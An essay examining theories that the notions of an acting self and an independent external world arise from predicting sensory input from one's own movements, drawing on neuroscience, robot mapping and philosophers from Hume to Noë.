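# The self as agent and the independent external world

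## The question and the terms it needs

What a creature sees, feels and hears changes when it moves. A family of theories in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience holds that the way these changes happen gives rise to the ordinary notions of a lasting self who acts and of a world that exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

The theories begin from the problem of telling one's own movement from movement in the world. When a person's eye turns to the right, the image of the room slides across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The image slides the same way when the eye keeps still and the room moves to the left, so the slide alone does not show which happened. The same problem arises with touch. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* gives the example of an earthworm, which shrinks from a touch but goes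 on crawling over ground that stimulates its skin in the same way. Something besides the stimulation must make the difference, and the obvious candidate is the worm's own activity.

A creature that predicts its sensory input from its own movements must assume an agent that stays the same from one movement to the next, and surroundings that stay the same whether or not the agent moves. On this view, the lasting self and the independent world are these two assumptions.

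*The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) states the thesis in nearly this form. Mukhopadhyay, a physicist, starts with a newly blind person learning their way around an unfamiliar home and applies the lesson to sight. The eyes jump two to four times a second, and the brain predicts what each jump will bring into view. In this account, the notions of the self as agent and of an independent external world both depend on this interaction between output and input.

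The word "must" is open to doubt. A creature could in principle get by with a long list that pairs each movement with the sensation that follows, and the list would include neither a self nor a world. But the list fails wherever the same movement from the same view can have different results, as when the door behind the creature is sometimes open and sometimes shut. To predict well there, the creature has to keep track of things it is not currently sensing. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in similar terms, as states of the environment that the creature cannot observe directly, plus a rule for how they change with its actions. This lends some support to the thesis's claim about the world. It is much less clear whether good prediction also requires a self, beyond a record of the creature's commands.

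### Input, output and the words for them

Most of the vocabulary goes back to a 1950 paper by the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt. In a passage quoted by Hoffmann (2018), they asked what happens inside the nervous system to the stimulation that a movement produces, reversing the usual question in the study of reflexes, which was what movement a given stimulus produces.

They called that stimulation reafference, meaning sensory input that one's own movement causes. Exafference is sensory input that anything else causes. If you push a door, the pressure on your palm is reafference, but if the wind blows the door against your palm, the same pressure is exafference. The two terms classify events, not sense organs. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) makes this point with the organs that jellyfish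 and other animals use to sense gravity, which respond to tilt whether the animal tipped itself by swimming or a wave tipped it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) works the idea through for an eye that turns 10° to the right. Count movement to the right as positive. Then

exafference = movement commanded + shift of the image.

The command is +10, the image shifts by −10, and the sum is zero, so the viewer sees nothing move. If the room slid 10° to the left in front of a still eye, the command would be 0 and the shift −10. The sum would be −10, and the viewer would see the room move left. Later work on eye movements has raised problems for this sum as an account of human sight, but the example is good enough to show what the two terms are for.

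For the addition to take place, information about the command has to reach the sensory parts of the nervous system. The signal that carries it there from the parts that produce movement is called a corollary discharge. An efference copy is a corollary discharge that directly copies the motor command. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) explains that the wider term has become common because such signals can start at many levels of the motor system and arrive at many levels of the sensory system. In the familiar example of speech, the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, responds less to a person's own voice while they are speaking than to a recording of it some minutes later. If experimenters distort the voice on its way to the speaker's ears, the response is strong again. So the signal seems to carry some detail about how the voice should sound,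 and not merely the fact that the person is speaking.

An animal can have plenty of reafference without corollary discharge. A sponge has no nervous system, but it has sensory hairs that detect the water current it drives through its own body. Jékely and colleagues think corollary discharge evolved later. Evidence that an animal senses the effects of its own movements therefore does not show that it can tell those effects from anything else.

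Proprioception is the sense of the position and movement of one's limbs, based on signals from receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. It lets people touch their noses with their eyes shut. Proprioception and corollary discharge usually occur together, but proprioception occurs alone when a nurse lifts a patient's relaxed arm. The patient feels the arm rise without having issued a command to move it.

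A sensorimotor contingency is a regular relation between a movement and the sensory change that follows it. When you lean towards a page, the letters look larger, and when you turn your head to the left, a sound from straight ahead gets louder in your right ear. These relations are facts about bodies and their surroundings, and they would hold even if no creature had learned them. A forward model is a learned mechanism inside a creature that predicts the sensory result of a motor command, and it may be wrong. *Hallucination Proneness Alters Sensory Feedback Processing in Self-voice Production* gives footsteps as an example. People hear their own as less intense than someone else's, supposedly because the brain has already predicted the sound. When prediction and input disagree, the brain can use the error to correct the model.

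The sense of agency is the experience of being the source of an action and its effects. The sense of ownership is the experience that a body part or sensation is one's own, whether or not one caused the movement. If a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks, the leg feels like yours, but the kick does not feel like your doing. If you press a switch and a lamp comes on, the light is your doing, though the lamp is not part of you. Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, note that ownership is vivid in both voluntary and involuntary movement. They also review the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in synchrony. People report that the rubber hand feels like their own, even though they have not moved. Some of what we call "self" may therefore not need action, so the thesis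 is best understood as a claim about agency.

Corollary discharge also differs from the sense of agency, although Whitford and Ford connect the two. Physiologists have found a single nerve cell that dampens a cricket's hearing while it chirps, but this does not imply that the cricket feels that it is producing the chirp.

### Lying outside, staying put, existing unperceived

The phrase "external world" combines several features of the world as people perceive it. Externality means lying outside the body, stability means staying in place while the perceiver moves, and independence means existing when unperceived. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume similarly distinguished the external position of objects, their independence of the mind, and their continued existence while nobody perceives them.

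A creature may distinguish input it causes from input it doesn't without having any of these. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* backs away when something touches its front end. Crawling forward also stimulates the front end, but a corollary discharge prevents the worm from reversing every time. Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, judges that this signal is enough to keep the worm going but probably not to give it a representation of stable surroundings.

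A scene can look external without looking stable. Someone with paralysed eye muscles who tries to look to the right sees the whole scene shift to the right. The sum for the turning eye gives the same result, since the command contributes +10 and the motionless image contributes 0. The room still appears to be in front of the viewer, but it seems to move. A lone point of light fixed to the wall of a dark room also appears to wander.

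Stability without independence is harder to find in an adult, but easy to describe. Suppose a creature corrects perfectly for its own eye and head movements, so that they never make things appear to move, but keeps no record of anything that has left its view. It would treat a ball that rolls behind a sofa as having ceased to exist. It would lack the belief in continued existence that Hume illustrates with a door. Sitting with his face to the fire, he hears a door behind him, and the sound fits his past experience only if the door he remembers went on existing while he wasn't looking.

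Frith argues that people experience the world as objective because they have allocentric representations, which locate things relative to one another (the cup is beside the kettle). These stay the same as a person moves, whereas egocentric representations, which locate things relative to oneself (the cup is to my right), change with every step. This seems to explain why people experience the world as stable. Experiencing it as independent requires more, because the representations must also keep track of things that are out of sight.

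Something can be outside one's control without being part of the independent world. Hume pointed out that pains are just as involuntary as colours and shapes, yet nobody supposes that a pain goes on existing unfelt. A toothache is exafference but not part of the external world. So a creature that sorts its input by whether it caused it does not thereby have the notion of an independent world, and a theory that derives the notion from this sorting needs a further step. Philosophers disagree about whether perception could supply that step. Hume held that independence can never be an object of the senses. Textor (2018), in *Perceptual objectivity and the limits of perception*, draws on the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker to defend the opposite view, that people can experience a thing as independent of the mind.

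### What "constructed" can mean

Writers on this subject often describe the self and the world as constructed, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The most modest claim is that creatures acquire the two notions by acting and noticing what follows. Mukhopadhyay proposes this for infants, and suggests that the process may start in the womb. The rival view is that the notions, or much of the machinery for them, are innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a nineteenth-century argument for this view, based on newborn animals that respond properly to distant things as soon as they open their eyes. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that the brain's navigation system shows organised activity before the animal has explored anything, and that action then brings this activity into line with the surroundings. If this pattern is general, action adjusts the two notions rather than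 creating them.

A stronger claim is that the notions consist in mastery of action. Everyone agrees that perception depends on action as a means, since we have to turn round to see what is behind us. The philosopher Susan Hurley gave the name "Input-Output Picture" to the view that perception depends on action only in this way. Defenders of the mastery claim reject that view. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, holds that "perceiving is a way of acting", and compares it to the way a blind person perceives a cluttered space bit by bit, by skilfully probing it with taps.

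The claim about learning and the claim about mastery have different implications for a person who learns to move in the ordinary way and later loses all power of movement. If action was only a means of learning the notions, they should survive the loss. If the notions consist in a skill, one might expect them to be lost too, though a defender can answer that the person still has the skill and merely cannot exercise it. Someone who had never been able to move would be a cleaner test.

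There is also the metaphysical claim that the world itself depends on the perceiver. Mukhopadhyay defends a version of it, using an interpretation of quantum mechanics to argue that the physical world people experience and their individual minds emerge together from a deeper reality that nobody experiences directly. This claim is separable from the hypothesis about infants. One can believe that babies learn the notion of an independent table by reaching for tables, and also that tables would exist without babies. Studies of robots, animals, infants and patients bear on the claims about learning and mastery. They can hardly bear on the metaphysical claim, because the researchers who run them already assume that the laboratory exists independently of anyone perceiving it.

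"Constructed" need not mean "constructed by acting". Farkas (2013), in *Constructing a world for the senses*, argues that the appearance of an experience-independent world comes from the structure of simpler sensory features, none of which presents a world by itself. Such a theory could be right even if movement played no special part in producing that appearance.

### Which comes first

Suppose that the two notions do have a common source in movement. It remains open whether one of them rests on the other.

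Several writers put the self before the external world. Jékely and colleagues describe a "body-self", a form of organisation in which an animal's actions and senses work together so that it behaves as a single unit. Once this has evolved, new kinds of sensing can draw on the existing division between the animal and its environment. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (Nagarjuna and Karnam, 2026) proposes a design for an embodied agent that models itself and then models the world in that self's frame. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* as a minimal model that mostly covers the worm's own repertoire of movements and includes little about its surroundings. None of this concerns a *notion* of self in the full sense. A body-self is a way of being organised, and an animal could have one without experiencing anything.

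A simple case supports the world-first answer. As a person walks, the view streams past in a pattern that contains information about which way they are heading. To use that information, they must treat their surroundings as fixed and work out their own movement from that. Hume's account of continued existence also tends towards this answer. He derives the belief in continued existence from the constancy of mountains, houses and furniture, which look the same each time he turns back to them, and he thinks the idea of the self is never very fixed in ordinary life.

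Yet Hume also gives a reason to think that neither the notion of the self nor that of an external world can come first. He observes that to perceive something as external to oneself, one would have to compare it with oneself, so both must be given. He concluded that the senses alone cannot present anything as external. Others agree that both must be given, and conclude that the two notions arrive together. Frith quotes the philosopher Rick Grush, who holds that to be a subject in an independent world is to interpret one's experience as coming from a point of view within a space that does not depend on that point of view. Mukhopadhyay likewise ties both notions to the same exchange of output and input.

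Order in time and order of dependence are different, and evidence about one can mislead about the other. An infant might acquire the notions of itself as an agent and of an independent external world in the same month, even though one depends on the other. A clear case of an animal, infant or patient with one notion but not the other would refute the claim that each needs the other. Always finding the two together would be less conclusive, because both might depend on some third thing, such as memory, without depending on each other.

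## The thought experiment of a newly blind person in an unfamiliar home

Mukhopadhyay uses an imagined case to support the view that the two notions come together. A man who has recently lost his sight moves into a home he does not know. At first he trips over and bumps into things. By moving about and groping, he gradually works out where everything is. Real blind people may learn a new place rather differently, but the argument requires only that someone could learn it this way.

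He might start by picking a spot, say just inside the front door, and a direction to face. From there he learns that if he walks straight ahead, he will bump into something large, and that if he turns left at that point, he will come to something soft that he can sit or lie on. These facts all have the form "if I do A, I will feel B", and together they make up a model of the home that lets him predict what he will touch next.

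The sensations on the blind man's skin change constantly as he walks around, but his model of the home does not change with them. According to Mukhopadhyay, this is because he assumes that he continues to exist and that the layout of the home does not depend on what he does.

Mukhopadhyay then proposes that sight works the same way. Only a small region in the centre of the visual field is sharp, and every jump of the eyes brings a different patch of the room into it. People do not notice this and see a steady room. Mukhopadhyay's explanation is that they are aware of the brain's predictive model, not the stream of patches. Mukhopadhyay adds that nerve pathways run backwards between all the stages of visual processing, as one would expect if the brain compares predictions with input. This is weak evidence, since such pathways also have a role in many other theories of vision.

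Mukhopadhyay points out that the blind man builds his model slowly and mostly consciously, and feels the raw touches from which he builds it, whereas the visual model forms quickly and automatically, and people are aware only of the finished product. This would explain why people still see many illusions after learning that they are illusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an eighteenth-century example from the philosopher Condillac, who had touched a painting and knew that it was flat, but still saw rounded figures in it.

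This difference may matter more than Mukhopadhyay allows. The blind man can think "I took four steps and then I felt the chair", and that thought includes the notion of a self who acts. Nobody has such thoughts about each movement of their eyes. If sight involves an assumption about an agent, it must be in some weaker sense, perhaps that the visual system handles changes caused by eye movements differently from other changes. That may or may not amount to a notion of self.

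### A missing chair

An example with invented numbers shows how the two assumptions work together. According to the man's model, a chair stands four steps straight ahead of the front door. One morning he counts four steps, reaches for the back of the chair and feels nothing. Suppose there are only two possible explanations: he miscounted and took three steps, or someone moved the chair. He thinks that he miscounts on 20% of such walks and that there is a 5% chance that someone moved the chair overnight. Either would certainly leave him grasping at air, so the odds that he miscounted are

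0.20 : 0.05 = 4 : 1.

(This ignores the small chance that both happened.)

Groping further ahead might not help much. If he found the chair one step on, he still couldn't tell whether he had stopped a step short or someone had pushed the chair back a step, so he needs another landmark. The kitchen doorway is in the wall to his left, level with the chair's usual place. He turns left, walks to the wall and feels for the doorframe, which is one step to the right of where he expected it.

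If he miscounted, this is what he should find unless he veered on the way to the wall, so say that it was 90% likely. If he counted correctly and someone moved the chair, the doorframe should have been right in front of him, and he would be a step off only if he had veered. Say that this was 10% likely. The odds that he miscounted are now

0.20 × 0.90 : 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.18 : 0.005 = 36 : 1.

He can be about 97% sure that he miscounted, so he corrects his estimate of his own position by a step and leaves the chair where it was in his model. If the doorframe had been where he expected it, the odds would have been 9 to 4 that someone had moved the chair. He would then have kept his estimate of his own position and moved the chair in his model.

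So he learned something about the chair by touching a doorframe, because his expectations about both depended on the same estimate of where he was standing.

Robot engineers know this problem well. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, describe a robot that has to build a map of an unknown place while working out where it is on that map. At each moment it has to calculate

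P(its position and heading, all the landmarks | everything sensed, all commands, the starting position).

The robot's starting position has the same role as the blind man's spot inside the front door. Most of the error in the estimated positions of landmarks comes from error about where the robot was when it observed them. The errors are therefore correlated, and the robot can know the distance between two landmarks accurately while being quite unsure where either of them is. For some years researchers tried to minimise these correlations to reduce the computation. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey write that the field's conceptual breakthrough was realising that the map gets better as the correlations grow.

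The blind man would also go wrong if he estimated his position and the state of the room separately. Before he tries the doorframe, he thinks there is an 80% chance that he is a step short and a 20% chance that someone moved the chair. If he treated these as unrelated, he would have to accept a 20% × 80% = 16% chance that he had counted correctly and the chair was in its usual place. But he has just reached for the chair and missed it, so he knows this combination is impossible. He has to estimate his position and the state of the room together. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the problem for robots without a map in the same terms.

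People seem to make similar judgements without being aware of it. Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, had 16 adults reach for a target with a hidden hand while watching a cursor on a screen. On some reaches the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by 2° or 4°, about the size of the participants' ordinary errors. On the next reach, participants corrected for about 59% of the rotation, but they hardly responded to their own errors. Kim and colleagues explain this with a model in which people estimate how likely it is that something external caused an error, and scale their correction to that likelihood. Similarly, the blind man should revise his model of the room if someone moved the chair, but not if he miscounted.

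Atsma, Maij and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Inference for Spatial Constancy across Saccades*, found something similar in vision. A computer shifted an object on the screen while participants' eyes were jumping, and participants then indicated where the object had been before. When the shift was 1° or less, their answers were drawn towards the new position, as if they assumed the object had stayed put. When it was 3° or 5°, the new position had no detectable effect. Atsma and colleagues also estimated how strongly each of the eleven participants expected objects to stay put. The average was 45%, but individual estimates ranged from 2% to 96%. If these estimates are accurate, people differ widely in how strongly they assume that their surroundings are stable.

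Besides a miscount or a moved chair, a third possibility is that the man's stride may have shortened since he lost his sight, a lasting change that he ought to learn. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*, studied this kind of uncertainty by having students learn to move a cup of water to a target. When the students switched to the other hand or to an identical cup, some of what they had learned about the weight carried over. Kong and colleagues calculated that 58% of the learning was tied to the hand and 25% to the cup. The students behaved as if they had divided the credit between themselves and the object, which is reasonable when the evidence doesn't show which is responsible.

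### Notions he already had

The example shows why anyone with a model like the blind man's has to keep track of both himself and the room, but it does not show where the notions of self and external world come from. The man had both before he recently went blind. He has spent his life among chairs and doors, so when he bumps into something large, he takes it for furniture because he already believes that rooms contain furniture that stays put. He had also long thought of himself as someone who does things.

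Mukhopadhyay separately hypothesizes how infants form the notions of self and external world, but the thought experiment does not support this hypothesis and may even count against it. If only someone who already assumes a stable self and a stable setting can build such a model, then building one cannot be how anyone first comes to assume them. A defender could reply that infants begin with a few unconnected regularities and gradually develop the two assumptions to make sense of them. The mapping robots do not support this reply, because their engineers build in the distinction between the robot and its surroundings before the robot moves. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey define a landmark as something whose true location is assumed not to change, and they represent the robot's position by a separate variable.

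The form "if I do A, I will feel B" also does not explain how the man knows that the chair he touches from behind today is the one he touched from the front yesterday. Schellenberg (2007), in *Action and Self-Location in Perception*, raises this problem for theories of sight that rely on knowledge of how things look from different viewpoints. Knowing how appearances vary does not tell you that two of them belong to one lasting object. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey describe a practical version. A standard method of robot mapping breaks down easily if the robot matches an observation to the wrong landmark, and matching is especially hard when the robot returns to a place after a long trip. The man must already be treating the chair as a lasting thing when he matches one touch with another.

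The man does need the notion of an independent world to consider whether someone moved the chair overnight, because he has to think of the chair as being somewhere while he was asleep. A creature that merely changed its expectation from "four steps, then chair" to "four steps, then nothing" would not need that thought.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea behind the thought experiment to George Berkeley, who argued in 1709 that seeing a thing at a distance amounts to expecting certain sensations of touch after moving a certain way. But Berkeley denied that anything exists outside all minds, and held that God keeps the sensations regular. So one could accept all of the blind man's predictions and still reject a world of matter. The predictions require independence only in the sense that something stays the same whatever the man does, and Mukhopadhyay claims no more than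 that at this point.

### Agent or passenger

The model must include a position and a heading, but it is less clear that it must include an agent. Suppose a nurse pushes the man around the home in a wheelchair without telling him where they are going. He counts the clicks of the wheels and feels the turns. When he reaches for the chair at the usual number of clicks and finds nothing, he faces the same two explanations. If the probabilities are the same, the odds are again 4 to 1, and then 36 to 1 after he touches the doorframe. His predictions now have the form "if the wheelchair rolls like this, I will feel B". He still needs to think of himself as a lasting thing with a location, but not as the source of the movement.

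Robots can also build maps without any information about commands. The formula above includes commands, but *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) describes a method that treats all information as constraints of the same kind, without explicitly distinguishing a model of the robot's motion from a model of what it observes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that the constraint linking one position to the next can come from odometry, which measures distance travelled, or from matching successive scans of the surroundings.

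The passenger cannot choose where to go next, so he cannot head for the doorframe to settle the question and has to wait until the nurse happens to pass it. Being able to act would get him better evidence sooner. But this shows only that action is a means to perception, which nobody disputes.

Schellenberg calls a similar worry the "sentient statue" objection. If perceiving the shape and size of things only requires knowing how their appearance would change as one's spatial relation to them changed, then being carried around should be enough. Noë answers that people can learn these patterns only by moving themselves. Schellenberg thinks this demands too much, because people can see the shape of an object unlike any they have come across before. In her view, perceivers need a capacity to act, but they can have it without using it, just as English speakers keep the ability to speak English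 while asleep. They represent their location as the place from which they perceive and from which they would act. For example, she says a cat judging a jump onto a chair must in some way represent where it is in relation to the chair.

Schellenberg's argument is about sight, but it applies easily to the man in the wheelchair, who counts as an agent because he knows what it would be to reach for the doorframe. It would not apply to someone who had never had the capacity to act, and she accepts that such a person could not perceive in the relevant sense. Laasik (2017), in *Action and Variation in Perception*, replies that her objections to Noë also raise problems for her own view. It is hard to see what an unused capacity to act adds to a map that the man could build by counting clicks. Schellenberg's case is stronger for features such as being within reach, which a person could hardly understand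 without some idea of what reaching is.

Experiments on adaptation to prisms give the passenger some support. In studies by Richard Held and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, people wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who moved their own hand adapted, but those whose hand the experimenters moved did not, even though they saw the same thing. Later experimenters found adaptation after passive movement, and even in people who kept still, as long as the conflict between the seen and felt positions of the hand was obvious. Active movement may have helped in Held's studies because people feel a limb's position more accurately when they move it themselves.

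### Which touches are his doing

Mukhopadhyay holds that the brain must distinguish its outgoing motor signals, which it interprets as coming from the self, from incoming sensory signals, which it interprets as coming from the external world. The brain's wiring to the sense organs determines which signals are which. This separates commands from sensations, but it does not separate sensations caused by the man's own movements (reafference) from those caused by outside events (exafference). A curtain that he reaches out to touch and one that the wind blows against his hand produce signals in the same nerves, but only the second suggests that a window is open.

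A corollary discharge could provide the missing distinction, but Mukhopadhyay does not mention it in this argument. The omission matters little in the blind man's case, because he knows whether he reached out. It matters a great deal in vision, because people are unaware of most of their eye movements, so something other than conscious knowledge has to make the distinction. Pezzulo and colleagues describe corollary discharge as a way of establishing the boundary between self and world.

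A command signal may not be the only way to do this sorting. The model of Kim and colleagues includes a cue based on the efference copy as well as vision and proprioception. To fit the model to their data, however, they had to merge the efference copy cue with proprioception, because the experiment could not distinguish the two. Proprioception alone might therefore be enough for some of the sorting, and a passenger has proprioception. If Mukhopadhyay wants the blind man's model to include an agent and not merely a traveller, the argument needs something like corollary discharge, and evidence that people could not form the notion of an independent world without it.

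### The theory of consciousness around the argument

Most of Mukhopadhyay's paper defends a theory of consciousness on which the mind is not purely physical. It holds that the deeper reality beneath the world of experience has physical and mental aspects. These are intertwined in the world of experience, which is supposed to allow conscious states to affect what the brain does. The thought experiment is connected to this theory by the idea of "meaning". Mukhopadhyay claims that physics can describe the brain's parts, connections and activity but not what the activity means, and that awareness of the self and the external world depends on the meanings the brain gives to its signals.

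The argument about the blind man needs only the weaker claim that the brain treats some signals as evidence about things outside and others as the result of its own commands. A robot that follows the method Durrant-Whyte and Bailey describe does the same, and engineers can explain exactly how. Mukhopadhyay could answer that a robot has only variables, and that having a notion of self or world requires conscious experience. Someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical could accept that requirement, along with everything else about the case.

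Robotics researchers state a similar thesis without this theory. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey, argues that an agent needs sensorimotor activity to have a minimal self, the basic sense of being the subject of one's experience. Mukhopadhyay also recommends first developing a theory of consciousness that researchers can test on brains and experience, and leaving aside for now how the deeper reality relates to individual minds.

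## Philosophical arguments linking agency to an independent world

The blind man's model of his home has to include a place for himself, but so does the model held by a passenger being pushed in a wheelchair. To show that people could not have the notion of an independent world without agency, one would have to find an experience of the world that only an agent can have, and the Scottish philosopher John Macmurray thought he had found one.

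### Walking into a wall

In *The Perception of the Other*, a chapter of *The Self as Agent* (1957), Macmurray imagines walking straight ahead in the dark and colliding with a wall. The harder he presses forward, the more strongly it resists, and if he had stopped a little sooner he would never have known it was there. By "the Other" he means anything that exists besides oneself, whether a thing, an organism or a person. His argument is roughly this:

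1. People experience resistance only when they are trying to do something and something prevents them.
2. They experience whatever prevents them as something other than themselves.
3. In the same experience, they are aware of themselves as the ones who are trying.
4. No other experience makes people directly aware that something besides themselves exists.

Only an agent can be directly aware of something other than itself, and it becomes aware of itself and the other thing together.

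Macmurray adds the case of a man struggling to stay upright in a gale. The wind pushes him, and he is aware of himself as what resists it. Since either the person or the world can do the pushing, Macmurray concludes that people do not first know themselves and then discover the world. He also thinks that acting depends on resistance. If you lean with all your weight against a jammed door and it suddenly opens, you fall, because the door was supporting your effort to open it. On this view, there could be no agent without a world to act on, which is a stronger claim than that agents notice the world.

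The premise about self-awareness establishes less than it seems to. In the preceding chapter, *Agent and Subject*, Macmurray stipulates that only persons act in the strict sense, and that nobody counts as acting unless they know they are acting. Anyone who meets resistance in his sense therefore already knows themselves as an agent, so colliding with the wall can't be how they first got the idea.

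The claim that no other experience would do rests on a contrast between touch and sight. According to Macmurray, sight is passive, because looking at a thing does nothing to it and we stop what we are doing in order to look. What we see is only a sign of what we would touch if we went there. He calls a reflection in a mirror an illusion because someone who walks to where the object appears to be will touch nothing. We can only touch a thing by pressing on it, and he holds that there are, strictly speaking, no illusions of touch. A creature that could see but not touch would have no way in practice to tell perceiving from imagining.

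Looking at a tree does nothing to the tree, but someone who stops walking to look at it still moves their eyes. As Ratcliffe points out in *Perception, Exploration, and the Primacy of Touch*, the psychologist J. J. Gibson likened exploring with the fingers to these eye movements. An intention to see something can also be frustrated. A man in a theatre who tries to see the stage from behind a pillar fails, and he learns about the pillar without touching it.

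Touch is also less active than Macmurray supposes. Ratcliffe's examples include a passenger on a moving bus who feels the bumps in the road, and someone who feels a texture because it slides across their skin. Cold surfaces also generally feel smoother than warmer ones, which counts against Macmurray's claim that touch has no illusions. He would reply that this is an illusion of feeling, not of touch, but if he reclassifies every mistake this way, his claim becomes true by definition.

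Resistance can also mislead. If the Other is whatever resists one's will, then a stiff knee that its owner tries and fails to bend counts as something other than its owner. And resistance lasts only as long as the pushing does, so pushing against a wall does not by itself give someone the belief that the wall is still there after they leave.

### A world that only partly obeys

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is something people do. If so, sight might provide the connection with agency that Macmurray found only in touch. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they imagine engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled vessel when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, and the buttons no longer do what they used to. By pressing buttons and observing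 how the panel changes, the engineers can work out which button controls which movement and which lights come from the cameras.

O'Regan and Noë think that nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as visual or tactile. In their view, the senses differ in their sensorimotor contingencies, the ways that sensory input changes as we move. Moving forward makes the image on the retina expand, and blinking blanks it out but doesn't affect sounds.

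They also describe a case in which movement reveals a property of an object whatever the wiring of the eye. Suppose the eye moves along a straight line, which for simplicity has no ends. Call the points on the line (x, 0), where x can be any number. If the eye shifts by a distance d, each point now falls where the point (x − d, 0) fell before. But x − d also takes every value, so

{(x − d, 0)} = {(x, 0)}.

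The line stimulates the same receptors as before. The signal would be unchanged even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, because scrambling the same pattern in the same way gives the same result. A wavy line would stimulate different receptors after most shifts.

This is an account of how people perceive properties such as straightness. In *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011), O'Regan adds an account of why what they perceive seems real:

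1. What people see and hear changes in regular ways when they move.
2. It also changes when they do not move, as when a bird flies off a branch, so it is not wholly under their control.
3. Thoughts and daydreams do not behave like this.

So an experience seems to be of a real world because the world partly obeys one's movements and partly does not.

Partial obedience to the will is not enough to mark something as an independent external object, and the obedience must be of the right kind. A person's own hand also partly obeys, since it moves on command but may shake or cramp. So do after-images, the coloured patches people see after looking at a bright lamp. They move when the eyes move and fade of their own accord, yet nobody takes them for objects in the room. The difference seems to be that you can't look away from an after-image and then look back at it. Looking away and back is close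 to what Henri Poincaré meant by compensable changes, which are sensory changes that one's own movement can undo.

Like the blind man, the engineers already have these notions, since they know that they are the ones pressing the buttons and that there is a vessel at the other end of the cable. The straight line raises the same issue. If nothing changes on the retina, the eye may have moved along a straight line or not moved at all. Only a viewer who can tell that the eye moved can learn anything from the lack of change.

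### Knowing when one is moving

The French researcher Olivier Gapenne thinks that proprioception provides this knowledge. Gapenne (2014), in *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, argues as follows:

1. To distinguish itself from the world, a creature must sort changes in its sensory input into those its own activity causes and those it does not.
2. In every sense except proprioception, the two kinds are almost always mixed.
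3. The receptors for proprioception respond to deformations of the body and, in natural conditions, to nothing else.

So proprioception tells the creature without ambiguity whether it is active, and it can use this to sort the rest of its input.

One objection Gapenne considers comes from Grey Walter's "tortoises", early wheeled robots with a light sensor and a shock sensor. They could find their way back to a lit nest to recharge, although they had nothing like proprioception. Gapenne answers that the tortoises never had to sort their input. They coped when the light moved or when they moved, but not when both happened at once, which is the usual situation for an animal.

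The other objection is that proprioception follows action too closely to reveal an external world. A creature with no other sense would find that its own actions determined every change it sensed. Gapenne replies that no known organism has only proprioception. He also doubts that proprioception matches action exactly, because gravity and friction always leave some uncertainty about the movement a motor command will produce.

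But if gravity and friction help to determine what the receptors detect, proprioception is not free of outside influence after all. And when a nurse lifts a patient's arm, it shows that the arm is moving but not what is moving it. A creature that also had information about its commands could work out more:

| Command sent? | Limb moves? | What the creature can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It probably moved the limb itself |
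| No | Yes | Something else moved the limb |
| Yes | No | Something is blocking the limb, or the muscles have failed |
| No | No | The limb is at rest |

When Macmurray walks into the wall, his legs receive the command to keep going but do not move as far as they should. The same happens to a person with a stiff knee, so the command and the movement alone are not enough to distinguish a wall from a stiff knee. To find out which it is, the person has to try something else, such as bending the knee where nothing blocks it.

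Gapenne also distinguishes between the idea that a change does not come from me and the idea that it comes from something at a distance, which are easy to confuse. People who use devices that turn camera images into touch can often tell that their movements affect the sensations, but still find it hard to believe that the source is in the room.

### Whether the sorting is circular

One objection to these arguments is that they are circular. If a creature forms the notions of self and world by sorting its input into "mine" and "not mine", it seems to need those categories before it can start sorting. The same objection can be raised against Macmurray's argument, since he says the man in the dark experiences the wall as something not himself.

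Macmurray answers that neither notion comes before the other, because to distinguish the self from the Other is to be aware of both. This avoids an infinite regress, but it does not explain how anyone comes to make the distinction. Gapenne offers more of an explanation. He points out that even single-celled organisms have some receptors that respond to their own deformation and others that respond to outside events, so he thinks the sorting is probably at work in the simplest living things. But sorting need not involve a notion, since a coin-counting machine separates coins by size without having any notion of size. Hume's example of pain has already shown that sorting alone does not supply the notion of an independent world, and sorting does not seem to supply a notion of self either.

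In *Why Should Any Body Have a Self?* (2017), Jakob Hohwy and John Michael propose that the self is a model that the brain infers. On their view, the brain is always trying to reduce the errors in its predictions, and to do this it must model the hidden causes of its input. Some of these causes lie inside the person and produce the person's behaviour, and the self is the brain's model of these causes.

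An example with invented numbers shows why this need not be circular. Suppose that a certain signal occurs in a creature's nervous system at half of all moments. The signal is in fact a command to the eyes, but nothing labels it as one. When it occurs, the image slides 95% of the time, and when it does not, the image slides 5% of the time. Overall, the image slides half the time, so a creature that ignores the signal can do no better than guess. Its uncertainty is 1 bit per moment, the same as for a coin toss. If it takes the signal into account, its uncertainty falls to

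−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The creature therefore does better if it treats slides that follow the signal differently from slides that do not, and it can learn this without any notion of "mine".

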